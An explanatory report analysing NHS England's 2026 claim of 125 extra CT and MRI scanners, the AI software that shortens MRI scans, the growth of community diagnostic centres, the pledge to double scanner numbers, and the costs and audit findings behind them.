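# NHS England's 125 extra CT and MRI scanners and its AI-accelerated MRI

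## What was announced, and how a patient gets a CT or MRI scan

On 3 November 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care, the British government's health ministry, and NHS England, the body that oversees the National Health Service (NHS) in England, announced that the NHS in England had 125 more CT and MRI scanners than in March 2024. Both types of scanner make pictures of the inside of the body, which doctors use to find cancer and plan its treatment. The announcement also covered software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to shorten MRI scans. The press release, the Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026), also went out in the name of Karin Smyth, the Minister of State for Health.

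The scanner count comes from NHS England's yearly *National Imaging Data Collection*. Imaging services report their equipment, staff, costs and activity for the previous year, and NHS England publishes the equipment figures for each NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals or other health services). The 2025–26 edition came out on the same day as the press release.

The main claims were these:

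- The NHS in England added 125 CT and MRI scanners between March 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 107 went to community diagnostic centres, which are NHS sites for planned tests and scans, often away from the main hospital.
- Those centres carried out nearly 2.2 million CT and MRI scans in the year to March 2026, about a million more than in the year to March 2024.
- AI acceleration software is now on 54% of the MRI scanners that can run it.
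- The software helps services carry out 14% more scans on average, with no loss of image quality.
- Every trust will have the chance to upgrade its compatible MRI scanners by 2029. A full rollout would allow up to 162,000 more checks a year on existing machines.

The Department of Health and Social Care presented all of this as a gain for cancer patients, arguing that more scanners would get people tested sooner and so speed up diagnosis and treatment.

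### What the two machines do

In a computed tomography (CT) scan, the patient lies on a couch that slides through a large ring, and the scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles around the body. A computer combines them into cross-sections, which it can also stack into a three-dimensional image. According to Cancer Research UK's patient guide, *CT scan*, doctors use the test to find out whether there is a cancer, where it is, how big it is and how close it is to nearby organs. Later scans show whether treatment is working. CT of the chest is one of the main tests for lung cancer. The X-rays from each scan slightly raise the patient's risk of developing a cancer in the future.

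In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses no X-rays, the patient lies in a short tunnel inside a powerful magnet while the machine sends bursts of radio waves into the body. The nuclei of hydrogen atoms respond with signals that a computer converts into pictures, as the American Cancer Society's *MRI for Cancer* describes. MRI shows soft tissue very clearly. Cancer Research UK's *MRI scan* lists the tumours it suits best: those of the brain and spinal cord, those that start in bone or soft tissue, and those of the pelvic organs, including the prostate, bladder, womb and ovaries. Doctors may also use MRI when a CT scan is inconclusive. In some cancers, it is better than CT at showing how deeply a tumour has grown into surrounding tissue, or whether what remains after treatment is still cancer.

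The NHS in England carried out 8.4 million CT scans and 4.9 million MRI scans in the year to July 2025, according to NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2025).

MRI is also much slower than CT. An MRI scan usually takes between 15 minutes and an hour, and can take longer, according to the NHS's *MRI scan*. The NHS's *CT scan* gives the usual time for CT as 10 to 20 minutes, but the scanning itself takes less. Healthdirect's *CT scan*, an Australian guide, notes that most of a CT visit is spent getting the patient ready.

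An MRI scan takes longer than a CT scan because the machines collect data differently. A CT scanner can cover a whole chest in one quick pass of the couch through the ring. An MRI scanner works with very faint signals, and it has to send radio bursts and record the response repeatedly to collect enough data for one series of pictures. The patient must keep still for a few minutes during each series or the pictures may blur, according to University Hospitals of Derby and Burton's *MRI*. One examination usually needs several series, because different settings show different features of the same tissue. The total time therefore depends on the part of the body and how many images the doctors need. The new software cuts the time spent collecting data by making usable pictures from less of it.

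A visit for a CT or MRI lasts longer than the scan. Before an MRI, staff go through a safety checklist for metal in the body, such as a pacemaker or surgical clips, and the patient may have to change clothes. Some patients need an injection of contrast medium, a dye that makes certain tissues stand out, and then wait for up to half an hour in case they react to it. Cancer Research UK tells patients that a CT appointment can take about an hour and a half, although the scan lasts 30 minutes at most.

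### From the GP to treatment

Prostate cancer illustrates the whole route well because an MRI scan comes near the start. It is the most commonly diagnosed cancer in England, with more than 56,000 new cases a year. The steps below follow *AI technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

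A man with possible symptoms of prostate cancer sees his general practitioner (GP), the family doctor through whom most people enter the NHS. The GP offers a blood test for prostate-specific antigen, a protein whose level often rises with the disease. If the level is high, the GP refers him urgently to a hospital. Doctors there should offer him an MRI scan as the first investigation if the suspected cancer seems confined to the prostate and he is fit for treatment that aims to cure it.

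The hospital now has to find him an appointment slot, which requires a free scanner and a radiographer to operate it. After the scan, a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, studies the images and writes up the findings, a step called reporting. A prostate report includes a score from 1 to 5 for how suspicious the images look. If the score is 3 or more, the man should be offered a biopsy, in which a urologist or specialist nurse takes small samples of tissue. If it is 1 or 2, he can decide whether to have one after talking it over with a clinician.

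A laboratory then examines the samples. If they contain cancer, doctors use the laboratory's findings, the blood test and the images to judge how dangerous it is. Depending on that judgement, the patient may have surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring with no immediate treatment.

NHS England's guidance allows nine days from the GP's referral for the MRI scan and any biopsy, then five for the laboratory result, or 14 in total. The national standard allows 28 days from an urgent referral to a diagnosis. According to Cancer Research UK figures cited by NICE, only 29% of the urological referrals that ended in a cancer diagnosis met that standard between October 2021 and June 2024.

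Many patients get a scan in other ways. Some come from an emergency department or a hospital ward. GPs can also order certain scans without first referring the patient to a specialist. In July 2025, they requested 14% of brain MRI scans and 12% of CT scans of the chest or abdomen.

### Where the time goes

For every scan, NHS England collects the date of the request, the date the imaging department received it, the date of the scan and the date of the report. The gaps between them show roughly where patients wait. The medians for July 2025 were as follows:

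| Type of scan | Request to scan | Scan to report |
|---|---|---|
| All CT | 1 day | Same day |
| All MRI | 20 days | 3 days |
| CT of chest or abdomen, ordered by a GP | 15 days | 5 days |
| Brain MRI, ordered by a GP | 23 days | 4 days |

NHS England cautions that these are not waiting-list figures. They combine emergency and planned scans and leave out appointments that patients missed or hospitals cancelled. The one-day figure for CT reflects the many scans of emergency patients and inpatients, who get priority. The GP rows are closer to the experience of someone who sees a GP about a worrying symptom.

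For the typical MRI patient, most of the delay comes before the scan, which is the part another scanner can shorten if the hospital has the staff to run it. Some of the 20 days may be deliberate, since doctors order follow-up scans well ahead of time.

The median wait for the report is shorter, but some patients wait a very long time. Nearly a million scan results in England took more than a month, according to Royal College of Radiologists census data in AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*. NICE says that radiology teams' capacity to read scans is already stretched. It adds that radiologists usually read prostate scans in the order they arrive, because nobody can tell which ones are urgent before looking. A man with an obvious tumour may therefore wait behind a dozen men with none.

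The radiologist sends the report to the doctor who asked for the scan, and that doctor gives the patient the result. The NHS tells patients to expect to wait one to two weeks for the result of an MRI scan, and up to four weeks for some CT scans.

More scanners therefore may not get patients their results sooner. Suppose a hospital scans 500 patients a week and its radiologists can report 500 scans. If a new scanner raises the number of scans to 600 and the hospital hires no more radiologists, 100 scans go unread each week. After ten weeks the backlog is 1,000 scans, or two weeks' work, so a patient scanned two weeks earlier than before gets the result no sooner. Backlogs can also form later if biopsy clinics or laboratories cannot keep up with the patients radiologists send on to them. In his comment for the announcement, Stephen Harden, the president of the Royal College of Radiologists,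 welcomed the scanners and said the NHS needs "the equipment and workforce".

### AI that makes the image and AI that reads it

The "AI-powered MRI technology" in the announcement is software that shortens the scan. *NHS expands cancer scanning capacity with AI and new equipment* (ICT&health, 2026), a trade-press report, uses the more exact term AI-supported image reconstruction. Reconstruction is the computation that turns the scanner's raw signals into a picture. The software does not search the picture for tumours or draft a report, and a radiologist still has to read the scan.

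Software that looks for tumours is separate from the software that speeds up MRI scans. NICE set out to assess seven such tools for prostate MRI, all of which work on images the scanner has already produced. They outline the prostate, mark suspicious areas, estimate the risk and write a summary, but the radiologist makes the final decision. They might also prioritise the most worrying scans. Acceleration software can shorten the wait for a scan, but this gives radiologists more scans to read, which these tools are meant to help with.

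The two are easy to mix up, partly because NICE published its draft guidance on the prostate tools on 23 October 2026, eleven days before the scanner announcement. The guidance proposed that the NHS use five of the tools for two years while researchers gather evidence, according to National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use*. Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology at Queen Mary University of London, called the evidence "limited" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*. He noted that a tool may be good at spotting abnormalities even if no one has shown that patients do better when it is used.

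The MRI software is also easy to confuse with a third programme, which provides AI tools that help radiologists read X-rays. The government has promised these tools to every NHS trust in England, with £20 million of funding, in *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. Half of trusts already have them and the rest are due to get them by 2029, so the coverage and deadline sound much like those for the MRI software.

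## The 125 extra scanners and the pledge to double the number

The figure of 125 is the difference between two yearly counts. NHS England gets the numbers for its National Imaging Data Collection from acute and specialist trusts, which run general hospitals and hospitals for particular fields such as cancer. The published series began in January 2024 with figures for March 2023. When an MP asked in July 2026 how many scanners NHS hospitals had in 2015 and 2020, the department replied, in the UK Parliament's *Tomography* (2026), that the published data did not cover those years. The collection therefore cannot show whether the recent growth is fast or slow compared with the 2010s.

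The table adds the 2026 count to the yearly figures compiled by the fact-checking charity Full Fact in *Is the government on track* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's press release gave the rise since March 2024 but no total, so the 2026 total of 1,472 is the earlier count of 1,347 plus the 125 extra scanners.

| End of March | MRI | CT | Total | Rise over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
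| 2023 | 587 | 675 | 1,262 | – |
| 2024 | 624 | 723 | 1,347 | 85 |
| 2025 | 656 | 757 | 1,413 | 66 |
| 2026 | – | – | 1,472 (derived) | 59 |

The derived total of 1,472 scanners is 17 more than the department had forecast. In July 2025 it told Full Fact, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it expected to have 680 MRI and 775 CT scanners in March 2026, or 1,455 in all.

The yearly increase has shrunk, though. The largest in the series, 85 machines, came in the year before the department's starting point. Some of that increase may reflect better record-keeping as trusts got used to a new data collection, but the figures show no faster growth since.

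The starting point, March 2024, also falls a few months before the Labour government took office in July 2024, and the previous government was partly responsible for the 125 machines. If the 66 machines of 2024–25 arrived evenly over the year, about 17 were in place before the election. Trusts had probably ordered others by then, since a room has to be prepared before a scanner can be installed. March 2024 is still a reasonable baseline because it is the closest count to the change of government.

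### What a net increase leaves out

The 125 is a net increase, so replacing a worn-out scanner adds nothing to it, even if the new machine is faster and breaks down less often. The NHS must therefore have installed more than 125 CT and MRI scanners in the two years, unless no trust retired any. The press release makes this unclear by describing the same 125 both as an increase in the number of scanners and as "new machines". Community diagnostic centres have 107 of them, which leaves 18 for everywhere else, so the number in ordinary hospitals barely grew, however many machines those hospitals replaced.

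It is unclear whether NHS England's equipment figures include hired and privately run scanners. Some trusts rent a mobile scanner in a trailer for a few months, and some pay a company to scan NHS patients on its own equipment. NHS England also collects information on outsourcing, but its introduction to the equipment figures does not explain how trusts should count these machines. If trusts leave hired scanners out of their returns, a centre that replaces one with a permanent machine adds to the count without giving patients any more scanners. Around the time of the 2024 election, the Royal College of Radiologists noted that 54 of the 160 community diagnostic centres then open were running on temporary capacity.

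The count also doesn't reflect how many hours each machine runs. NHS England's *London patients to benefit from faster care* (2026) describes a plan to install two more MRI scanners at the community diagnostic centre in Wembley from October 2026, too late for the March count. NHS England expects the pair to provide more than 26,000 extra scans a year, or 13,000 each. The average MRI scanner in England does roughly 7,500. Wembley can plan for more because its MRI service is open from 8am to midnight, seven days a week. A hospital might gain as much by running its existing scanner for similar hours as by buying a second one and running both for a normal working day.

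### How far away the doubling is

Wes Streeting, then Labour's health spokesman, promised in October 2023 that a Labour government would double the number of NHS scanners. The party repeated the promise in its 2024 manifesto and proposed a "Fit For the Future" fund to pay for it. According to Medical Device Network's *Labour manifesto pledges more diagnostic tools for UK hospitals*, the manifesto's reasons were that the NHS had fewer scanners per person than other countries and that many of its machines were too old.

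Full Fact interprets the pledge as covering England only, because the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services. It puts the deadline at mid-2029, since Labour originally spoke of doubling the number "over a parliament". Doubling the March 2024 total would mean 2,694 scanners.

By March 2026, with nearly two-fifths of the time gone, the NHS had added 125 of the 1,347 scanners it needed, or 9%. It had added an average of about 62 a year over those two years. At that pace, the total would reach about 1,660 in March 2029, more than 1,000 short of the target. If the number instead grew by a steady 4.5% a year, the total would be only slightly higher, at about 1,680. To reach the target by March 2029, the NHS would have to add about 407 scanners a year, more than six times as many as now. At the current rate, it would reach the target in about 2045.

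A more generous baseline is the count for March 2023, the most recent when Streeting made the pledge, though NHS England had not yet published it. Doubling that count would still require a total of 2,524 scanners, far more than the NHS is on course to have.

The plans announced so far also do not point to a large enough increase. In the UK government's *NHS patients to get quicker tests and scans closer to home*, ministers promised four new community diagnostic centres during 2026 and 2027 and improvements to 32 others. If all 36 sites gained both a CT and an MRI scanner, which is more than the government has promised, that would be 72 machines, about what the NHS already adds in a little over a year.

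The final count may also come too late for the deadline. NHS England has taken between seven and eleven months to publish each count, so the March 2029 count would probably appear that autumn or the following winter. Anyone judging the pledge in mid-2029 will have to rely on the count for March 2028, when the total would be about 1,600 at the current pace.

### What ministers now say

Ministers have said little about the target. In October 2025 an MP asked what progress the government had made towards doubling the number of scanners. Smyth (2025), in *Tomography*, listed sums of money for diagnostic services and pointed to the published counts, but gave no target or date. Another MP asked in February 2026 about doubling scanner "capacity", and Smyth (2026), in *Tomography*, gave much the same answer. The minister neither withdrew nor repeated the pledge in either reply, and the department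 left it out of the November press release.

The government could more easily meet a test based on "capacity", the word used in the second question, because faster software and longer opening hours add capacity without adding machines. But the software could contribute only a little to a doubling. The department estimates that a full rollout would allow up to 162,000 more checks a year, about 3% of the number of MRI scans the NHS already carries out.

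Streeting became health secretary, but Yvette Cooper has since replaced him, and Andy Burnham has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Lister (2026), in *Burnham and Healey extinguish NHS funding hopes*, cites a Times report that Burnham and his chancellor had written to Cooper to confirm that the NHS would get little relief from its funding problems. A late rush to buy a thousand scanners therefore looks unlikely.

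### The cost of the scanners and the money available

Labour originally put the cost of the pledge at £171 million a year for five years, or £855 million in total. In February 2024, while Labour was still in opposition, the health department put the total at £1.49 billion. In the UK government's *Opposition policy costing* (2024), officials assumed that the NHS would buy 316 scanners a year for four years, at £840,000 for a CT scanner and £1 million for an MRI scanner in 2021–22 prices. They then added 5% for installation and an allowance for inflation.

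Running the new machines would cost more than buying them. The officials assumed that doubling the number of scanners would double the number of scans, and priced each extra CT scan at £89 and each extra MRI scan at £140. On that basis, the new machines would cost about £1.4 billion a year to run once they were all in use. That is roughly £1.1 million per scanner, so a trust would spend about as much on running a scanner in its first full year as it had spent on buying it.

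The costing deserves some suspicion because it covers an opposition party's policy and came from a department run by that party's rivals. But officials left out building work beyond the 5%, maintenance, and the cost of training and hiring extra staff, all of which would have raised the total. They also left out bulk-buying discounts and any savings from AI, which would have lowered it.

At the same prices, 125 scanners would cost between £105 million and £125 million, and the 1,222 still missing between £1 billion and £1.2 billion, before installation and inflation. The government has set aside sums of that order, but for many purposes at once:

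- The Budget of October 2024 included £1.5 billion for surgical hubs and diagnostic scanners. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Scanners, shortfalls and stark statistics* took this as "seemingly" reconfirming the pledge. Full Fact could not establish how much of it was for scanners.
- The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years ahead, provided more than £6 billion over five years for diagnostic, elective and urgent care. This includes £600 million for diagnostics in 2025–26, which has to cover new community centres, new hospital scanners and the replacement of the oldest machines. According to Full Fact, the spending also covers the MRI acceleration software.
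- In July 2026 the UK government's *10 Year Capital Plan for Health and Social Care* (2026) described around £5 billion of spending up to 2030 on much the same purposes, including diagnostics, emergency departments and surgical hubs.

All of this is capital, which is money for buildings and equipment rather than wages and other daily costs. Under the plan, the department's yearly capital budget rises from £11.5 billion in 2024–25 to £15 billion in 2029–30, a 16% increase after inflation. But the Autumn Budget on 28 October 2026, six days before the scanner announcement, cut health capital by £1 billion over four years to help pay for defence, according to HSJ's *Treasury takes £1bn from health capital for defence* (2026). The cut averages £250 million a year, less than 2% of the budget planned for 2029–30.

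That is small compared with the planned growth, but scanners have to compete with repairs for money. The 10 Year Capital Plan put the cost of overdue maintenance on NHS buildings at £15.9 billion in 2024–25. The Lowdown, a news site that campaigns for more NHS funding, reported in *Budget set to cut NHS capital funds* (2026) that the cost had passed £17 billion by October 2026. A hospital with a failing roof or electrical system may have to pay for repairs before scanners.

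### Replacing old machines

NHS England advises trusts to replace CT and MRI scanners after ten years. In March 2024, 17% of the machines were older than that, according to the parliamentary answer *Tomography* (Smyth, 2025). That is about 230 scanners. The minister said the share had fallen in recent years, helped by about £260 million of national funding over five years. Trusts are supposed to pay for other replacements from their own capital budgets.

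Katharine Halliday, then president of the Royal College of Radiologists, described the drawbacks of old scanners in Digital Health News' *UK ranks lowest internationally for number of scanners per million* (2024). They work more slowly, produce poorer images and give higher doses of radiation than modern ones. (The last point applies only to CT.)

Keeping 1,472 scanners within the ten-year limit means replacing about 147 a year on average, more than twice the recent yearly growth in the total. The £260 million would have bought around 50 to 60 scanners a year at the prices in the department's costing, so trusts would have had to fund most of the rest. None of these replacements would help to double the number of scanners. The department's officials assumed in 2024 that every new machine would work alongside the old ones, which is the only way to double the count, but this would leave patients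 with the slow and unreliable scanners criticised in the manifesto. A government short of money has to choose between more scanners and newer ones, and a hospital whose only MRI scanner keeps breaking down may benefit greatly from a replacement, even though it would not count towards the pledge.

The share of scanners more than ten years old can also fall without any of them leaving service. Adding 125 new scanners to the March 2024 total would by itself lower the share from 17% to under 16%, but more machines pass the ten-year mark each year and raise it again.

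### England and other rich countries

The argument for doubling rested largely on comparisons with other countries. Labour cited research by the King's Fund, a health think tank, which found that the NHS had fewer scanners per person than all comparable countries, including Japan, New Zealand, the United States and Greece. In July 2024, Digital Health News reported that the UK ranked lowest for scanners per million people. The government agreed a year later, describing the UK in its 10 Year Health Plan as "far behind other countries".

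Like the UK, Canada has universal health care and does badly on this measure. Nadeem Esmail and Mackenzie Moir of the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, found that Canada has fewer and older machines than most similar countries, as reported in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Canada still lags globally on DI* (2026).

Such rankings need care because England's count covers NHS imaging services but not scanners that private hospitals use only for private patients. A national total that includes private clinics will look higher where those clinics do much of the scanning. The number of machines per person also doesn't measure how many hours a day they run or how many patients need them.

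England has nearly 59 million people, so 1,472 CT and MRI scanners is about 25 per million. The figure was about 23 in March 2024. Doubling the number of scanners would have raised it to about 46.

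## Community diagnostic centres and the extra million scans

The programme to build community diagnostic centres accounts for 107 of the 125 extra scanners. A typical centre offers CT, MRI, ultrasound and echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart), as Meghana Pandit, NHS England's national medical director, told MPs at a hearing for the Public Accounts Committee's *Reducing NHS waiting times for elective care* (2025). The more advanced centres also do endoscopy, in which a clinician looks inside the body with a camera on a thin tube. GPs and hospital doctors can both send patients directly to a centre.

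The centres grew out of a review of NHS diagnostic services that Sir Mike Richards, the first NHS National Cancer Director, carried out after the NHS Long Term Plan of 2019. The Covid-19 pandemic then left a large backlog of tests. *Community diagnostic centres* (Merriel, Lee and Neal, 2021) reports that NHS England announced 40 centres in October 2021 and that further funding soon raised the planned number to 100. The centres were meant to give people faster tests, clear the backlog and keep patients out of hospitals, where they might catch or spread the virus.

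The plans grew again in September 2022, when the government promised up to 160 centres, which would help the NHS carry out up to 17 million tests by March 2025. By August 2023, 127 had opened, according to The King's Fund's *Two years how are community diagnostic centres doing* (2023). NHS England has since approved 170 permanent sites, and its programme team reported through the Royal College of Pathologists (2025) that 169 were operating in April 2025. Some are in shopping centres, on university campuses or at football stadiums. Others, despite the name, are on hospital premises, according to the Health Research Authority's *Evaluation of CDCs*.

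Acute trusts host the centres, which may also take patients from other trusts. Private companies do some of the work. The government has been extending opening hours into evenings and weekends. By September 2025, 98 of the 170 centres were open 12 hours a day, seven days a week, according to a letter to the committee from the heads of the health department and NHS England (Jones and Mackey, 2025). Those centres are open 84 hours a week, compared with 50 for a department that works ten hours a day from Monday to Friday.

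Patients seem to like the centres. Sir Jim Mackey, NHS England's chief executive, told the committee that about 93% were satisfied. Healthwatch England spoke to visitors for *A local diagnosis* (2024), and 70% of them had reached the centre in under half an hour. But most people had no choice of location or appointment time, and local Healthwatch teams found barriers at several sites for deaf people, people with mobility difficulties and people who needed an interpreter.

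The Department of Health and Social Care used the new Manchester and Trafford centre as its showcase. The centre cost £19.2 million and officially opened on 29 October 2026, five days before the announcement. At the prices officials used in 2024, one CT and one MRI scanner would cost less than £2 million, about a tenth of that sum. Most of the money probably went on the building and other equipment. The year in which the centres did their 2.2 million scans ended seven months before the opening, so any scans done there since then will count towards later totals.

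The government is spending £237 million on the four new centres and the improvements to 32 existing ones that it promised for 2026 and 2027. Only 17 of the 32 will gain new rooms along with equipment such as scanners, according to Health Business' *£237 million to expand Community Diagnostic Centres*. The other 15 will get smaller additions, such as clinic rooms or hearing tests.

### Why planned scans run faster away from emergencies

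In hospitals, emergency patients and patients with appointments often need the same scanner. Mackey told the committee that hospitals may move or cancel a booked scan when an emergency patient comes in. The new centres were partly meant to prevent this by giving patients with appointments separate scanners.

Suppose a hospital scanner has 24 appointment slots a day and staff keep four free for emergencies. On a quiet day, two emergency patients need a scan and two slots go unused. On a busy day there are six, and two people with appointments have to come back another time. A centre with no emergency patients can book all 24 slots and will probably use them all, except when patients do not turn up.

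Part of the difference comes from the patients. Most people at a centre can walk in and get onto the couch unaided, while a patient from intensive care may need several staff and extra equipment. If a centre takes the simpler cases, its scanners will do more scans a day than the hospital's, even when both teams work equally well. The hospital's average may also fall because it keeps the patients who take longest to scan.

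In March 2025 the centres carried out 17.7% of the country's MRI scans and 13.4% of its CT scans, according to NHS England's *Diagnostic Waiting Times and Activity Statistical Report* (2025). The CT share is probably lower because so much CT is for emergencies.

### Where the million comes from

Community diagnostic centres carried out nearly 2.2 million CT and MRI scans in the year to March 2026, up from about 1.2 million in the year to March 2024. The extra million is the difference between these totals, so it covers only the centres. The Department of Health and Social Care explained this well down its press release. Higher up, Smyth said that "the 125 new scanners and rollout of AI technology" were helping to deliver around a million extra scans every year. A reader could easily mistake the million for the increase across the whole NHS, or for the output of the 125 machines.

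The increase for the whole NHS was larger. The table combines the centres' totals with the national totals from NHS England's monthly diagnostics figures. NHS England's *NHS Diagnostic Waiting Times and Activity Data* (2026) provides the totals for the later year.

| Scans (millions) | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CT | 8.19 | 9.21 | 1.02 (12%) |
| All MRI | 4.35 | 5.01 | 0.66 (15%) |
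| CT and MRI together | 12.54 | 14.22 | 1.68 (13%) |
| Community diagnostic centres | about 1.2 | nearly 2.2 | about 1.0 |
| Everywhere else | about 11.3 | about 12.0 | about 0.7 (6%) |

The centres accounted for about 60% of the national increase, and their share of all CT and MRI scans rose from just under 10% to about 15%. Hospitals and other providers also did more scans than before.

The national increase may be slightly overstated. NHS England later revised its total for the year to March 2025 upwards by 0.6%. The table uses the first published figure for the year before, and a similar revision to that figure would cut the increase by about 80,000 scans. NHS England's adjustment for working days also lowers the two-year growth from 13% to about 10%.

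A separate NHS England collection, drawn from radiology departments' computer systems, shows a similar rise. Its CT totals are lower, but CT and MRI scans combined rose by roughly 1.75 million over the same two years. This estimate is based on the growth rates in NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025) and the provisional figures NHS England published in July 2026.

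However, growth has slowed. According to the monthly figures, the number of CT and MRI scans rose by 7.8% in the year to March 2025 and by 4.5% the following year.

### How much of the work could have moved from hospitals

NHS England says the centres' figures "should exclude" services that moved there from existing sites, so all the activity in them counts as additional. But the rule does not exclude scans of patients who would previously have gone to a hospital. If a GP who used to send people to the hospital for an MRI scan now sends them to a centre, the hospital still has its MRI service, so the centre's scans count as additional. The hospital then has free slots, which it may fill with other patients.

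The national totals cannot reveal how often this happened, because nobody knows how many scans hospitals would have done without the centres' expansion. They do allow a rough test, though:

- If none of the extra million would otherwise have taken place in hospitals, the other providers' growth of about 6% is what they would have managed anyway.
- If half of it would have, the other providers would have grown by about 10% without the centres' expansion.
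- If all of it would have, they would have had to grow by about 15% in two years.

The last case is hard to believe. Places other than the centres gained only 18 scanners in those two years, an increase of less than 2%. Hospitals could have run their machines for longer or paid private companies to do more, but probably not enough to raise the total by 15%. Quite possibly, a few hundred thousand of the million extra scans would have taken place in hospitals anyway, but a large part of the increase was very probably new capacity.

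Lloyd Hatton, a Labour MP on the committee, asked Mackey whether the NHS was "just shifting" where tests take place. Mackey replied that NHS England had initially been very concerned about this, but that the total volume of tests had grown significantly. Demand had also grown, including from emergency patients, and had quickly filled the new capacity. The year before, an NHS England spokesperson had similarly told HSJ (2024) that the centres were meant to add capacity, not to replace hospital services.

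The totals support Mackey on volume. However, NHS England's director for elective care, Mark Cubbon, told the same hearing that in a similar programme, the new surgical hubs for routine operations, some of the work had moved from very busy existing sites. This happened particularly where a hub was next to a hospital. Diagnostic centres on hospital premises may run the same risk, because the hospital can easily send patients to them.

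The King's Fund has warned, as Pulse reported, that the centres will fall short of their aims unless the NHS employs more diagnostic staff overall rather than taking them from hospitals. If a centre recruits radiographers whom the local hospital cannot replace, some of the centre's scans will only make up for scans the hospital can no longer do, even though no service has moved.

### A million scans from 107 machines

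To do all of the extra million scans, the 107 new scanners at the centres would each have had to do about 9,300 a year. An MRI scanner booked in half-hour slots for 12 hours a day would examine 24 patients a day, or 8,400 a year if it ran seven days a week for 50 weeks. So even if all the new machines had been MRI scanners working those hours, they could not have produced the million on their own.

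But an unknown number are CT scanners, which are much faster. Dividing the national totals by the number of machines gives roughly 12,000 scans a year for a CT scanner and 7,500 for an MRI scanner. If half of the 107 were CT and half MRI, and all ran at those rates for a full year, they would do just over a million scans. Some MRI scanners can also do far more than 8,400 scans a year. The Wembley plan is based on 13,000 for each machine, running 16 hours a day.

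These averages somewhat overstate how many scans NHS machines do, because the totals include scans that private companies do for the NHS on their own equipment. IHPN, the trade body for those companies, estimates from a survey of providers that they did over 30% of NHS MRI scans and 8% of CT scans in 2025–26. Much of this work is not visible in official figures, according to IHPN's *The Missing Picture*, because a subcontractor's scans are counted under the NHS organisation that hired it. IHPN has an interest in a high estimate, but if this one is even roughly right, NHS-owned MRI scanners average well under 7,500 scans a year.

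Timing is a bigger problem. The 107 scanners were counted at the end of March 2026, and one that arrived that February had done hardly any scans by then. If the machines arrived evenly over the two years, they did as much work in the final year as about 80 machines running all year. At the national averages, those 80 would do about 780,000 scans, leaving more than 200,000 of the extra scans unexplained.

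The monthly figures also suggest that scans did not rise in proportion to the number of scanners. In March 2025, halfway through the period, the centres did about 178,000 CT and MRI scans. March is a busy month, but allowing for that, the annual rate was already around 2 million, so about four-fifths of the increase had taken place. Over the following year, 59 of the 125 scanners arrived, but the rate rose by only about a tenth.

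The increase just before that was surprisingly steep. The centres did about 113,000 CT and MRI scans in August 2024, according to HSJ's figures, so the number rose by 58% over the next seven months. At the average rate for a scanner in England, the extra scans would have needed about 80 more machines, which is more than the whole NHS added in the year to March 2025. Some of the jump may come from incomplete early returns, which trusts may well have corrected upwards since. HSJ's shares for the centres in August 2023 imply only about 67,000 scans that month, while the department's total for the year to March 2024 averages 100,000 a month.

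Several other things could have supplied the rest of the million:

- Centres extended their opening hours, which gave existing scanners more patients.
- Some scanners started work during the year to March 2024. They were already in the starting count of machines, but they had only a few months of scans in the starting total. Two years later they contributed a full year's work.
- Centres may have used hired scanners, which may be missing from the equipment count.
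- The AI software added some MRI scans, but probably not many, since the department expects no more than 162,000 a year even from a full rollout across hospitals and centres.

The new machines at the centres could thus have done most of the extra million scans, but probably not all of them. The other 18 of the 125 did none, because the million includes only scans at the centres. The department would have been more justified in crediting the centres as a whole, including their staff and longer hours.

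### What auditors and researchers have found

In March 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reviewed NHS England's diagnostics, surgery and outpatient programmes. It examined how well NHS England had managed each one and compared what it had delivered with what it had planned. In *NHS England's 2022 elective care transformation programmes did not meet all targets*, the National Audit Office put spending on the centres and other diagnostic equipment at about £2.2 billion since 2022–23. The centres' share of tests for patients on the waiting list had grown as planned, from 7% in 2023 to 13% in 2024.

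The National Audit Office judged diagnostics the best of the three programmes. It praised NHS England for tracking the diagnostics programme's costs and results and reporting them clearly, but concluded that NHS England needed to understand better what all three programmes were achieving for patients. The number of tests had risen on schedule, while the share of patients waiting more than six weeks remained far above the target.

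The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, was harsher in November 2025. It found that ministers had approved billions of pounds without enough attention to what the money would deliver and without any focus on patient outcomes. The committee blamed the missed waiting target on a shortfall of 3.6 million tests, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Billions spent to tackle NHS waiting lists*. It recommended that NHS England and the government report on patient outcomes and explain how they would meet the six-week standard.

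The centres were also behind schedule on the promise of up to 17 million tests by March 2025. A parliamentary inquiry published by the Royal College of Pathologists (2024) counted only about 5 million since July 2021. HSJ reported that the total had reached 10.4 million by August 2024. At that month's pace, it would have reached about 14 million by the deadline.

At the September 2025 hearing, two months before the committee's report, Cubbon accepted that the NHS had missed its waiting target. He said demand for tests had grown far more than planners had assumed, and that NHS England was working with the medical royal colleges to cut unnecessary and duplicate tests. Mackey gave a simpler reason: "We could do more tests if we had more money." So a trust that gets a new scanner from national funds may not be able to afford to run it in the evenings.

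Academic evidence on the centres is thin. *The effect of community diagnostic centres on volume and waiting time* (2024), a study of their early years by economists at the University of York, found no effect on waiting times and suggested that demand may have risen because tests were more available. A GP may hold off ordering a scan if the wait is three months, but order it readily if the patient can have it next week. In that case, the centres would increase the total number of scans without shortening the queue. The benefit to patients would depend on how often the extra scans found something that mattered.

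A wider review, *The Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Community Diagnostic Centres*, covered 20 studies of 12 diagnostic centres. It found some evidence that such centres can shorten waits and relieve pressure on hospitals, but the results were mixed and most studies used weak methods. Most of the centres were inside hospitals and many studies concerned only cancer, so the findings may not apply to a general centre in a shopping precinct. According to the review, value for money may also depend on whether a centre runs at full capacity. A scanner's purchase price is fixed, so a centre that opens for only half the week pays about twice as much per scan for the machine as one that opens all week.

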